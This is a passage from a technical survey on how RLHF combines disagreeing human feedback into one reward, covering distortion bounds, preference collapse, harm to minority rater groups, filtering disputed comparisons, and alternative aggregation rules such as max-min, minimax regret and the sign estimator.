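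Nobody has established which row of the table describes real raters. As an example, Gölz and colleagues suppose that raters pick the worst output over the best 1% of the time. That gives a $\beta$ of 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34 for Nash learning, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

### Comparisons about outputs the model won't write

The guarantee for pooled rewards collapses when training must stay near the reference policy but the comparisons are about other outputs. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which the distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$. Here is a version with rounder numbers, for $\beta=5$:

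| Output | Value to 95% of raters | Value to 5% of raters | Average utility | Share of sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 2.5% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 95% |

A beats B 69% of the time when raters compare them directly, but raters rarely make that comparison. Most comparisons are with C, which B beats 5.6% of the time and A beats 4.2% of the time. B does better because its few supporters feel strongly. The pooled reward therefore ranks C first, B second and A last.

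This ranking does no harm if the policy can write C. But suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C. The distance limit then keeps the policy from writing C more than rarely, but lets it choose freely between A and B. Training moves the policy towards B, although A's average utility is 3.8 times as high. In the original construction, the ratio of A's average utility to B's is about 220 at $\beta=10$. Nash learning favours A instead, because the rival policies must also stay near the reference policy, which effectively limits the game to A against B, and A wins that comparison.

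However, the mismatch has to be enormous. In this example, B's fitted reward is about 0.06 above A's, while C's is about 2.9 above B's. A penalty weak enough to turn the 0.06 gap into a strong preference for B over A would also make the model write mostly C, unless the reference policy wrote C with a probability below $10^{-60}$. It is ordinary for one particular long text to have a probability that low, but a model that assigned it to a whole kind of answer would effectively never write that kind. Developers might come closest to this if they trained a weak model on comparisons between a much stronger model's answers.

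*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, supports this milder reading. It analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, where the scores are capped so that they can't get too extreme. In a representative case, the distortion is roughly proportional to $\beta B$, ignoring logarithmic factors. $B$ is a cap on the logarithm of the ratio, in either direction, between how often an output appears in the comparisons and how often the reference policy produces it. If the two frequencies never differ by more than a factor of ten, $B$ is 2.3. If they match exactly, the distortion is of order $\beta$, which is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Developers can get close to a match by sampling the outputs they compare from the reference policy.

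The results so far assume that the two outputs in a comparison are drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if some outputs tend to be paired with particular others, the distortion of pooled reward learning can be arbitrarily large at any $\beta$. They point out that Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by fitting the same kind of score, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Its top model could in principle be much less useful to the average user than one further down, though they have not shown from the votes that it is.

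### Shortfalls measured on ratings

Brodkey and colleagues measured the shortfall using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the rescaled ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee always won. Each method then assigned each coffee a probability of being served, with the four probabilities kept within a fixed distance of equal probabilities.

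The researchers calculated the distortion separately for six overlapping groups, such as people with children and people who work from home, and averaged the worst group's distortion over repeated runs. The average was 1.28 for Nash learning, 1.08 for their own method (which can serve different mixtures to different groups), and 1.12 for serving all four coffees equally often without training. Nash learning had raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

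A repeat of the exercise used six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", rated by Claude Haiku 4.5 playing 16 different personas. The worst group's distortion was 1.74 without training, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.07 with the group-based method. Training helped here partly because two of the six answers were wrong, and the untrained policy gave them a third of the probability.

These ratios are much smaller than the theoretical worst cases. The theory gives no finite bound when choices are perfectly consistent. At $\beta=4$, where the bound for the whole population is 2.07, Nash learning's worst-group distortion was 1.27 for coffee and 1.32 for the answers. But with only four coffees, the comparisons are unlikely to miss a strongly preferred option, and a language model produced the personas' ratings. The main comparison also leaves out ordinary reward learning, so it provides little evidence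 about how much a deployed assistant loses by pooling feedback.

### What a low distortion would leave out

Distortion compares a policy only with the best single policy for everyone, so a policy with perfect distortion may still serve people badly. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, half of users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Any policy that treats all users the same gives an average utility of 0.5, and so has a perfect distortion of 1. An assistant that knew which kind of user it was talking to could give everyone a utility of 1.

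Average utility is a disputed goal. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) adds to the previous section's case for weighted sums of utility with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under this theorem, a society must use such a sum if its preferences under risk are consistent and it is indifferent whenever all its members are. This argument doesn't determine the weights either. Wojtowicz and colleagues also study objectives that cap the harm to any person or group. Halpern and colleagues give an example where one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

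Using the same $\beta$ for everyone is also a strong assumption about people. If a rater cares a great deal but answers inconsistently because they are tired, the method treats their preferences as weak and underestimates what they stand to lose.

Like the Borda theorem, the theory applies to one prompt at a time. A guarantee that holds for every prompt also holds for the average over prompts, but only if developers can estimate win rates and adjust the policy separately for each prompt. Gölz and colleagues leave open how much average utility users lose when a model wrongly infers those win rates from votes on other prompts.

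## What happens to the trained model as disagreement grows?

As people disagree more, the reward gap between two outputs shrinks. Optimisation can still amplify a small gap until the model produces little except the output the majority prefers.

Suppose a share $q$ of raters favour output A by 3 units and the rest favour output B by 3. A's win rate is $q\,\sigma(3)+(1-q)\,\sigma(-3)$, and the pooled gap is the log-odds of that rate. When everyone favours A, it wins 95.3% of comparisons and the gap is 3. If one rater in ten switches to B, B's share of the votes rises from 4.7% to 13.8% and the gap falls to 1.83. The last two columns of the table show how often the trained policy writes A if the reference policy wrote both outputs equally often.

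| Raters who favour A | Pooled gap | A's share with $\lambda=1$ | A's share with $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 1.83 | 86% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 0.76 | 68% | 99.95% |
| 60% | 0.37 | 59% | 97% |
| 55% | 0.18 | 55% | 86% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

With $\lambda=1$, the policy writes A as often as A wins comparisons, which is 68% of the time when raters split 70–30 in favor of A. With $\lambda=0.1$, it writes A more than 99.9% of the time, even though disagreement has cut the reward gap by three-quarters. At this lower setting, the smaller gap noticeably changes the output only when raters are close to evenly split.

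The last row also assumes unlimited votes. If evenly split raters cast only ten votes on the pair, one output will lead by at least 6 to 4 three times out of four, by luck alone. If the reward model fits a 6-to-4 result exactly, a policy with $\lambda=0.1$ produces the leading output 98% of the time. Real reward models share information across prompts, which evens out some of this noise.

Near-certainty can give raters higher utility on average. Suppose each rater gets 3 units from their favourite output and nothing from the other. With a 70–30 split in favour of A, a policy that always writes A gives an average utility of 2.1, while the 68–32 policy gives 1.72. The mixed policy uses the same mix for everyone, so A's supporters get B about a third of the time. But B's supporters get 0.96 on average from the mixed policy, and nothing from the policy that always writes A.

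### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, where a model virtually disregards minority preferences. They give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90–10 or 20–80, and it can't learn the split from a model that always gives the majority's answer.

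For two outputs, the policy formula from the first section becomes

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p$ is A's win rate. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that typical penalties therefore raise the population's preferences to the 10th or even the 100th power. This also affects choices that hardly anyone cares about. If raters pick one of two synonyms 55% of the time, the 10th power turns that into 88%, and the 100th power makes the other word disappear.

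The formula contains a second cause of collapse, which Xiao and colleagues emphasise. Even with $\lambda=1$, the policy matches the raters' split only if the reference policy wrote both outputs equally often. If it wrote B 99 times as often as A, and A wins 68% of comparisons, the trained policy still writes A, the majority's choice, only 2% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference policies are by sampling two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B. The reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is responsible, because a text's probability is the product of one probability per token (a word or part of a word). If one response is 20 tokens longer and each extra token has a probability of one half,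 those tokens alone make it about a million times less likely.

This is weaker evidence of collapse than it looks, partly because there are far more possible long responses than short ones. A model can therefore write long answers often even though each one is very improbable. To show that a viewpoint has disappeared, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways to express it.

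Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the usual penalty with $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability across outputs. The optimal policy then produces each output with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so its preferences match the reward model's. When they applied this term to all possible text, the model produced gibberish, including one answer that repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times, so they restricted it to text to which the reference policy gave a reasonably high probability.

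The adjusted method reduced the mismatch between the policy's and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. However, Llama's responses became less varied, with entropy, the paper's measure of diversity, falling from 1.05 to 0.79. Their average length also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The reward model pools everyone's votes, so even a policy that matched it perfectly would reproduce only the pooled win rates.

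Stopping the optimiser early can reduce the bias, because it leaves the policy closer to its starting point. Xiao and colleagues argue that early stopping can't remove the bias, because the policy that training converges towards is itself biased. In this case, better convergence makes the outcome worse for the minority. Halpern and colleagues likewise say that strong optimisation can amplify majority views already in the reward model. The bias and its amplification can both arise in a single round of training, before any model is trained on its own outputs.

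### How badly can one reward serve a minority?

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward and the reward that would suit a particular group. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features. If $v_{\text{pooled}}$ lists the pooled weights and $v_u$ the weights that fit group $u$, then

$$\lVert v_{\text{pooled}}-v_u\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-s_u)}{4D}$$

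where $s_u$ is the group's share of the raters and $D$ is the largest possible length of a feature list. With two groups, $\varepsilon$ is how far apart their choice probabilities are, on a scale from 0 to 1. With more groups, it measures how much further group $u$ is from some other group than the remaining groups are. The "minority" in the proof is the group with the most unusual preferences, which needn't be the smallest.

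In the 70–30 example, with a single feature equal to 1 for A and −1 for B, the majority's weight is 1.5, the minority's is −1.5 and the pooled weight is 0.38. The minority's reward therefore differs from the pooled reward by 1.88. The groups' choice probabilities differ by 0.905, which gives a bound of $0.905\times0.7/4=0.16$.

The bound is correct but very loose, partly because the proof overestimates how quickly votes respond to the weights. The logistic curve's slope never exceeds $\tfrac14$, and using that value in the same argument makes the bound eight times as large, or 1.27 in this example. The bound also stops growing once groups disagree almost every time, because $\varepsilon$ can't exceed 1. If both groups' preferences became ten times as strong, the true mismatch would keep growing but the bound would barely change. Shrinking a group from half the raters to almost none only doubles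 the bound.

The proof also assumes that a single reward can match all the pooled win rates, which is always possible for one pair of outputs but often impossible for three or more outputs. Chakraborty and colleagues state a similar bound for the trained policy. Their proof uses the square of the reward mismatch, but the published formula omits the square, so the formula is stronger than the proof supports.

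### Outvoted groups in simulations

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with simulated raters. GPT-4 played 60 users. Some wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, and the rest wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. They trained one pooled reward model for each mix of the two groups. The last column of the table is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

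| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the drop in the minority's accuracy comes as the ratio of majority to minority goes from 1:1 to 2:1. This makes sense because accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, and when the groups disagree about a pair, a small majority is enough to decide that. A developer who tested the model on a typical sample of raters might not notice the drop, since weighted accuracy is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1.

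The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, a language model, on these rewards and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the untrained model's. At 1:1, the trained model won 56% of comparisons by the first group's standard and 52% by the second's. At 10:1, it won 55% and 45%, so training had made it worse by the standard of the second group, now the minority. The 50 test prompts were too few to establish a drop of this size on their own, but two other pairs of simulated groups showed a similar decline.

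Groups can lose out even when their wishes are compatible. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and hardly cared about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and hardly cared about sentiment. A short positive review would have pleased everyone, but the pooled model wrote long positive ones. Max-min training, which tries to raise the score of the worst-off group, produced short positive reviews, so the model was capable of writing them.

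A pooled reward can fail even when the groups of raters who disagree are the same size. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, ran an entirely synthetic experiment with three groups of 20 simulated raters. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed and one technical, and each followed its preference 80–85% of the time. The raters made 971 comparisons, and the researchers tested the reward models on raters held out of training.

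| Reward model | Overall | Best-served group | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 46.9% | 56.2% | 40.3% |
| Separate models for three clusters | 67.9% | 73.1% | 63.5% |

The pooled model did no better than guessing, as one would expect if three conflicting preferences roughly cancelled out. Gopinadh and colleagues describe the result as a majority dominating two minorities, but the three groups were the same size, so size can't explain why one did better. The reward models were simple classifiers, and nobody trained a policy on them. The simulation shows that pooling can erase a signal that separate models recover, but not how often this happens with real raters.

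### Do reward models notice when people disagree?

In the calculation at the start of this section, the reward gap shrinks as raters divide. This requires the reward model to have information about which pairs are divisive, or to predict it from the text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models can do this on 500 held-out pairs from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

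One of their models learned to predict the HelpSteer2 raters' combined scores on a five-point scale. It scored the two outputs in a pair an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, and 0.86 apart when most called the pair a tie. The gap was 1.22 when raters disagreed, and 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred each output. Both gaps were closer to the one for a clear winner than to the one for a tie, the first only barely.

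They also tested whether a small gap in reward scores could identify strongly divisive pairs, using AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on every individual vote scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. One likely reason is that pairing a long answer with a short one divides raters but also produces a large gap in reward scores. A policy trained on such scores would favor one side of a dispute almost as strongly as if everyone had agreed.

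Models that predict a spread of scores did somewhat better, with the best reaching 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. That is better than guessing, but they would still misclassify many pairs. Similarly, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that a reward model able to predict several separate peaks did so more often on examples where people's ratings diverged more.

Automatic evaluation may miss the problem too. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a language model as a judge, it preferred one answer in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When raters disagreed over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A model trained to refuse whenever some users object would score lower on such a test.

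### Whose disagreement goes into training

The majority preference depends on whom the developer hires. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared expert and crowd raters on part of MultiPref and found that their majorities picked opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons. These reversals were about as common between closely matched models as between models of very different quality. Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so identical rankings don't show that the two groups' feedback would produce the same reward model.

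In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal amounts of feedback from different groups.

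| Feedback compared | Measure | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

The differences are statistically significant but small, which fits with how much people disagreed within each group. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 within the groups. Using feedback from a single demographic group therefore removes only part of the disagreement.

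GPT-4o-mini scored all the trained models, so these figures also depend on how it rates emotional awareness. Its scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did, so they might have rated the models trained on their own feedback higher than GPT-4o-mini did. Ali and colleagues did not ask each group to judge the finished models.

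### Does dropping disputed comparisons help?

If disagreement weakens the reward signal, a developer could train only on comparisons that raters agree about. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether this works.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, using comparisons of summaries from OpenAI's Reddit project that had several votes. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one was a deliberate mixture, and one was random. In one low-agreement pair, two summaries of a question about a road trip got 11 votes each. In a high-agreement pair, all 22 raters chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

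The reward model trained on mixed data predicted held-out votes most accurately, and the low-agreement model was clearly the worst. The researchers also measured the rank correlation between each model's scores and expert ratings of news summaries, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training data | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
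| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Gooding and Mansoor recommend a range of agreement levels, but their averages support only a narrower conclusion, since the mixed set tied with the high-agreement set and the random set beat both. High-agreement data did especially well on factual consistency, where the mixed data did badly. When they trained a small summarising model on each reward, the mixed data gave the most overlap with human-written summaries, while high-agreement data did not improve two of the three overlap measures.

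The low-agreement result makes sense because raters often split over summaries that are about equally good, so the winner is close to random. In high-agreement pairs, the winner is reliable but often obvious, so a reward model can learn to spot bad summaries without learning what separates a good one from a very good one.

Ali and colleagues found a much larger cost to dropping disputes. They trained models on the same toxicity ratings, processed in five ways.

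| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use the first rater only | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The result in the last row is probably due largely to the amount of data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 responses, so the unanimous set would have contained only about 260. The paper doesn't report a comparison with equally small samples of disputed ratings. Keeping every rating also gave about three times as many ratings as using one per response.

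Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both reduce each response to one rating. Averaging cut toxicity by 45% more than majority voting did. This is probably because raters used a five-point scale, so an average keeps some information about how strongly the outvoted rater felt, which a majority vote discards.

Majority voting looks less harmful in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiment. Their Bradley-Terry models predicted individual votes on MultiPref with 66.3% accuracy when trained on majority labels and 64.8% when trained on every vote. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%. But a majority label usually preserves which answer was more popular, and these scores measure how often a model picks that answer, not what happens to the people who were outvoted.

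The clearest evidence for filtering is the simulation in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, where unanimous labels brought the rankings about four points closer to average utility. If every type prefers A to B, A must have the higher average utility, so unanimous labels always give the right order. Disputed labels could give the wrong order because the simulated types had real differences in taste.

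These results may all hold for their own data. Filtering out disputed pairs helps if their labels mislead the reward model and enough undisputed pairs remain. It hurts if the disputed pairs contain the finer distinctions, or if removing them leaves little data. None of the four studies trained policies on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered data from real people and then asked each group of raters to judge the results.

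Filtering also doesn't make a model neutral on the disputed question. If a developer deletes every comparison between A and B, and the remaining comparisons don't lead the reward model to score them differently, A and B get the same reward. The trained policy then produces them in the same proportion as the reference policy did. If the reference policy produced A nine times as often as B, the trained policy will too, regardless of which one the raters preferred.

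## What other rules turn divided feedback into one objective?

A developer can change the rule that combines disputed comparisons instead of dropping them. The alternatives to pooling have different aims, and many require knowing which votes came from the same person.

### One population, three answers

Suppose 70% of raters love long answers, 30% love short ones, and both types find a medium answer decent.

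| Output | Value to type 1 (70%) | Value to type 2 (30%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Short | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |

One rule maximises average reward. Another, called max-min, maximises the reward of whichever type is worst off. A proportional rule writes each type's favourite as often as that type occurs among raters. With no penalty for leaving the reference policy, the rules give these results:

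| Rule | What the model writes | Type 1 gets | Type 2 gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | always long | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Max-min | always medium | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Proportional | long 70%, short 30% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

Pooled training would also pick the long answer, which has the highest Borda score. The average-reward rule switches to the medium answer if type 1's share falls below 60%, while max-min would pick the medium answer even if type 2 were only 1% of raters. Under the proportional rule, the model never writes the medium answer because it is nobody's favourite. Type 2's average reward is then 1.5, half of what it would be if the model always wrote medium answers.

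More data can't settle which rule is best, since this example already assumes that we know everyone's values. Choosing long answers over medium ones gives seven out of every ten people 2 units more each and the remaining three people 3 units less each, which is a good trade under averaging. Max-min reflects the view that no group should get nothing when a decent compromise exists. Proportionality divides answers among groups a bit like seats in a parliament, which might suit restaurant recommendations. But if the short answers were factually wrong, few people would want the model to write them 30% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues for average reward but calls the choice "inherently a social and policy question".

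### Getting closer to average reward

Anonymous votes are not generally enough to determine which output has the highest average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows how much a developer can gain from knowing more about the raters.

The least demanding method only needs pairs of votes that came from the same person, whoever that was. It corrects the win rate that DPO predicts, to allow for how much raters differ:

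$$P(A \text{ over } B)\approx\sigma(h)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

Here $h$ is the log-probability gap that DPO uses, $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function, and $V$ is the variance of the reward gap across raters. The developer first trains a model to predict how likely the same person is to make both of two given choices. The developer then uses that model to estimate $V$ and runs DPO with the corrected formula.

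In the earlier population, where 60% of raters prefer A by 2 units and 40% prefer B by 5, A wins 53% of comparisons. For the policy that maximises average reward, plain DPO predicts only 31%. The corrected formula predicts 79% with the true variance of 11.8. With the paper's method of estimating $V$ from paired votes, which would give about 4.0 here, it predicts 47%. Neither prediction is exact, because the approximation works best when raters differ only a little. In a small simulation with three types, plain DPO favoured a compromise with a lower average reward, while the corrected version favoured the right outputs. Doubling the correction the theory calls for worked even better.

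A developer can learn the right policy exactly with much more information. Suppose there are several equally common types of people, and someone of each type votes on every pair. The second method keeps only the unanimous votes. With two types, if one prefers A by 2 and the other prefers B by 5, both vote for A 0.6% of the time and for B 11.8% of the time. B wins 95% of the unanimous votes because people who strongly prefer B hardly ever vote for A.

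That 95% is $\sigma(5-2)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a unanimous vote equal the sum of the types' reward gaps, which is the average gap times the number of types. Multiplying $h$ by the number of types in DPO's loss therefore gives the policy with the highest average reward, after the usual penalty.

But this method throws away 88% of the comparisons in the example. The paper proves that with more than three types, a loss that depends on the outputs only through the policy and the reference policy must ignore every disputed comparison if it is to reliably find the right policy. The paper's experiment with Llama-3-8B avoided the problem by redrawing the simulated types' votes until they all agreed, which isn't possible with real raters.

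A third method uses all the votes. The developer trains a separate reward model for each type of rater, averages the models' scores, relabels every comparison in favour of the output with the higher average, and then runs ordinary DPO. This requires knowing each rater's type, and training and storing a reward model for every type.

### Counting who wins, not by how much

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep the votes anonymous but make an assumption about how raters differ. They replace the logistic loss with one that only checks whether the winner has the higher score:

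$$L_{\text{sign}}(r)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x_i,w_i)-r(x_i,l_i)\big)$$

Each vote adds −1 to the sum if the reward model ranks the pair the same way and +1 if it doesn't, however large the gap between the two rewards. If the model can rank a fixed set of outputs in any order, and all pairs are equally common, the best fit is the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, which is the ranking Kemeny's voting rule chooses.

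The method assumes that raters' reward gaps are spread symmetrically around the average gap. For every rater who favours A by 3 more than average, another favours it by 3 less. If the average gap is zero, these differences cancel and A wins half the time. A positive average gap makes every rater more likely to pick A, so A wins more than half the time. The majority's choice therefore always has the higher average reward. Normally distributed tastes, a standard assumption in economics, satisfy this condition.

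The paper assumes that each output's values are symmetric around their average, but that isn't enough for its proof. Suppose three equally large groups value output A at −1, 0 and 1, and output B at 0, 1 and −1, respectively. Both sets of values are symmetric around an average of zero, but A wins only 47% of comparisons. The proof works if the gaps between the outputs' values are symmetric too.

Ordinary pooling can fail even under the stronger assumption, if the reward is a weighted sum of features. Aouad and colleagues show that when differences between outputs follow a normal distribution, the pooled weights are proportional to an average of raters' own weights in which raters with more variable votes count for more. People with strong preferences vote predictably, so they count for less. In one example, half of raters have weights of 2 and −1 on two features, and the other half have weights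 of 0 and 1. The average weight on the second feature is zero, but the pooled fit gives it 23% as much weight as the first because the second group has milder preferences and counts for more.

The new loss is hard to minimise because small changes to the scores usually don't change it. Aouad and colleagues replace the jump from −1 to +1 with a smooth curve, which they make steeper as training goes on. The rest of the training stays the same.

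The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people based on long interviews with real Americans. For 43,834 pairs of answers, GPT-4o-mini played each person and gave the probability that the person would prefer one answer to the other. They fitted a reward function to each person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. They then drew simulated votes and measured how often each trained reward model disagreed with the average about which answer was better.

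| Spread of preferences | Disagreement, pooled loss | Disagreement, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Largest artificial increase | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The reduction in the first row is 29%, although the paper's text also mentions 40%. The angle between the learned weights and the true average weights fell from 63° to 41°. Both methods ranked most pairs correctly, but their weights still pointed far from the true average.

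The sign estimator also beat the clustering method from Chakraborty and colleagues, which fits a separate reward model to each group of raters. Two clusters did better than pooling, but three or five did worse than two. Clustering might do better with more votes per person, since each simulated rater had cast only five, which is very little evidence for sorting people into groups. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the method predicted preferences more accurately than pooling and several methods that model groups did.

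When tastes aren't symmetric, the sign estimator ranks options by the majority's preference. In the 60/40 population above, it ranks A first even though B has the higher average reward, and it would do so no matter how strongly the minority preferred B. A developer would therefore have to know something about how tastes are distributed before trusting it.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Max-min training needs to know which votes came from the same rater, but it doesn't need to know anything else about them. Chakraborty and colleagues maximise

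$$\min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward function of group $u$. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with a reward model for each one. The algorithm assigns each rater to the model that makes their votes most probable, retrains each model on its own raters' votes, and repeats. Once the groups are settled, it checks which group is worst off under the current policy, uses PPO to take a step towards that group's reward, and checks again.

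In the experiment with simulated raters, some wanted answers suited to primary-school pupils and others wanted answers suited to PhD students. After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted every rater into the correct group. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's standards, preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

| Simulated groups | Max-min | One pooled reward, groups of equal size |
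|---|---|---|
| Primary school and PhD | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% |
| Second pair of groups | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% |
| Third pair of groups | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% |

Max-min did better for all six groups, but most of the differences are small for a test with 50 prompts. Its advantage is larger against pooled models trained on lopsided mixtures, where the minority's win rate could fall to 44%. Equal groups are the fairer comparison, though, because the paper describes the raters used for clustering as evenly split. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes max-min training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

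Max-min also has the weakness described earlier, that it compares reward levels between groups, which votes can't measure. In the opening example, adding 10 to all of type 1's values would change nobody's votes but would switch max-min's choice from the medium answer to the short one. A developer has to choose how to put the groups' scores on the same scale, and the result may depend on that choice.

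Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is how much reward it loses compared with a policy trained only for that type. Always writing the long answer gives type 2 a regret of 5, and always writing the short one gives type 1 a regret of 5. The medium answer gives each type a regret of only 2, so this rule chooses it. Adding 10 to all of type 1's values doesn't change the choice, because the 10 cancels out when regret is calculated.

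Their method begins with a mixture version of DPO that trains one policy per type. It starts with several copies of the reference policy and estimates how likely each rater $j$ is to belong to each type $u$:

$$\gamma_{ju}=\frac{s_u\prod_i P_u(\text{vote } i)}{\sum_v s_v\prod_i P_v(\text{vote } i)}$$

Here $s_u$ is the type's estimated share of raters, and $P_u$ is the probability its policy gives to each of the rater's votes. If two types are equally common, and their policies give probabilities of 70% and 40% to a rater's only vote, the rater has a 64% chance of belonging to the first type. After five such votes, the chance is 94%. The algorithm then retrains each policy on everyone's votes, weighting each vote by the probability that its rater belongs to that policy's type. It updates the shares and repeats. Chakraborty and colleagues assign each rater to one group, whereas here the votes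 of a rater whose type is uncertain help train several policies.

A developer who knows a user's type can simply use that type's policy. Otherwise, a second algorithm trains a single policy for everyone. It runs DPO on all the votes, measures each type's regret, gives more weight to the votes of types with high regret, and repeats. It can calculate regret from the policies alone:

$$R_u(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_u}\left[\lambda\log\frac{\pi_u(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\lambda\log\frac{\pi_u(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

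The two terms are the type's average reward under its own policy $\pi_u$ and under the shared policy $\pi$. The unknown constant for each prompt cancels, as it does in DPO. In the opening example, the pooled votes favour the long answer at first, so type 2 has high regret and its votes gain weight. When the two types count equally, the medium answer wins 54% of its comparisons with each of the other answers.

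This second algorithm is an approximation, because the exact version would have to generate new text continually and keep every type's policy in memory. Chidambaram and colleagues prove guarantees for a restricted version that only combines the policies already trained. Both stages also depend on finding the right types. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) presents mixture methods like this as a way to combine serving several groups with optimising a policy directly, but repeats the warning that pairwise votes may not carry enough information to tell the types apart.

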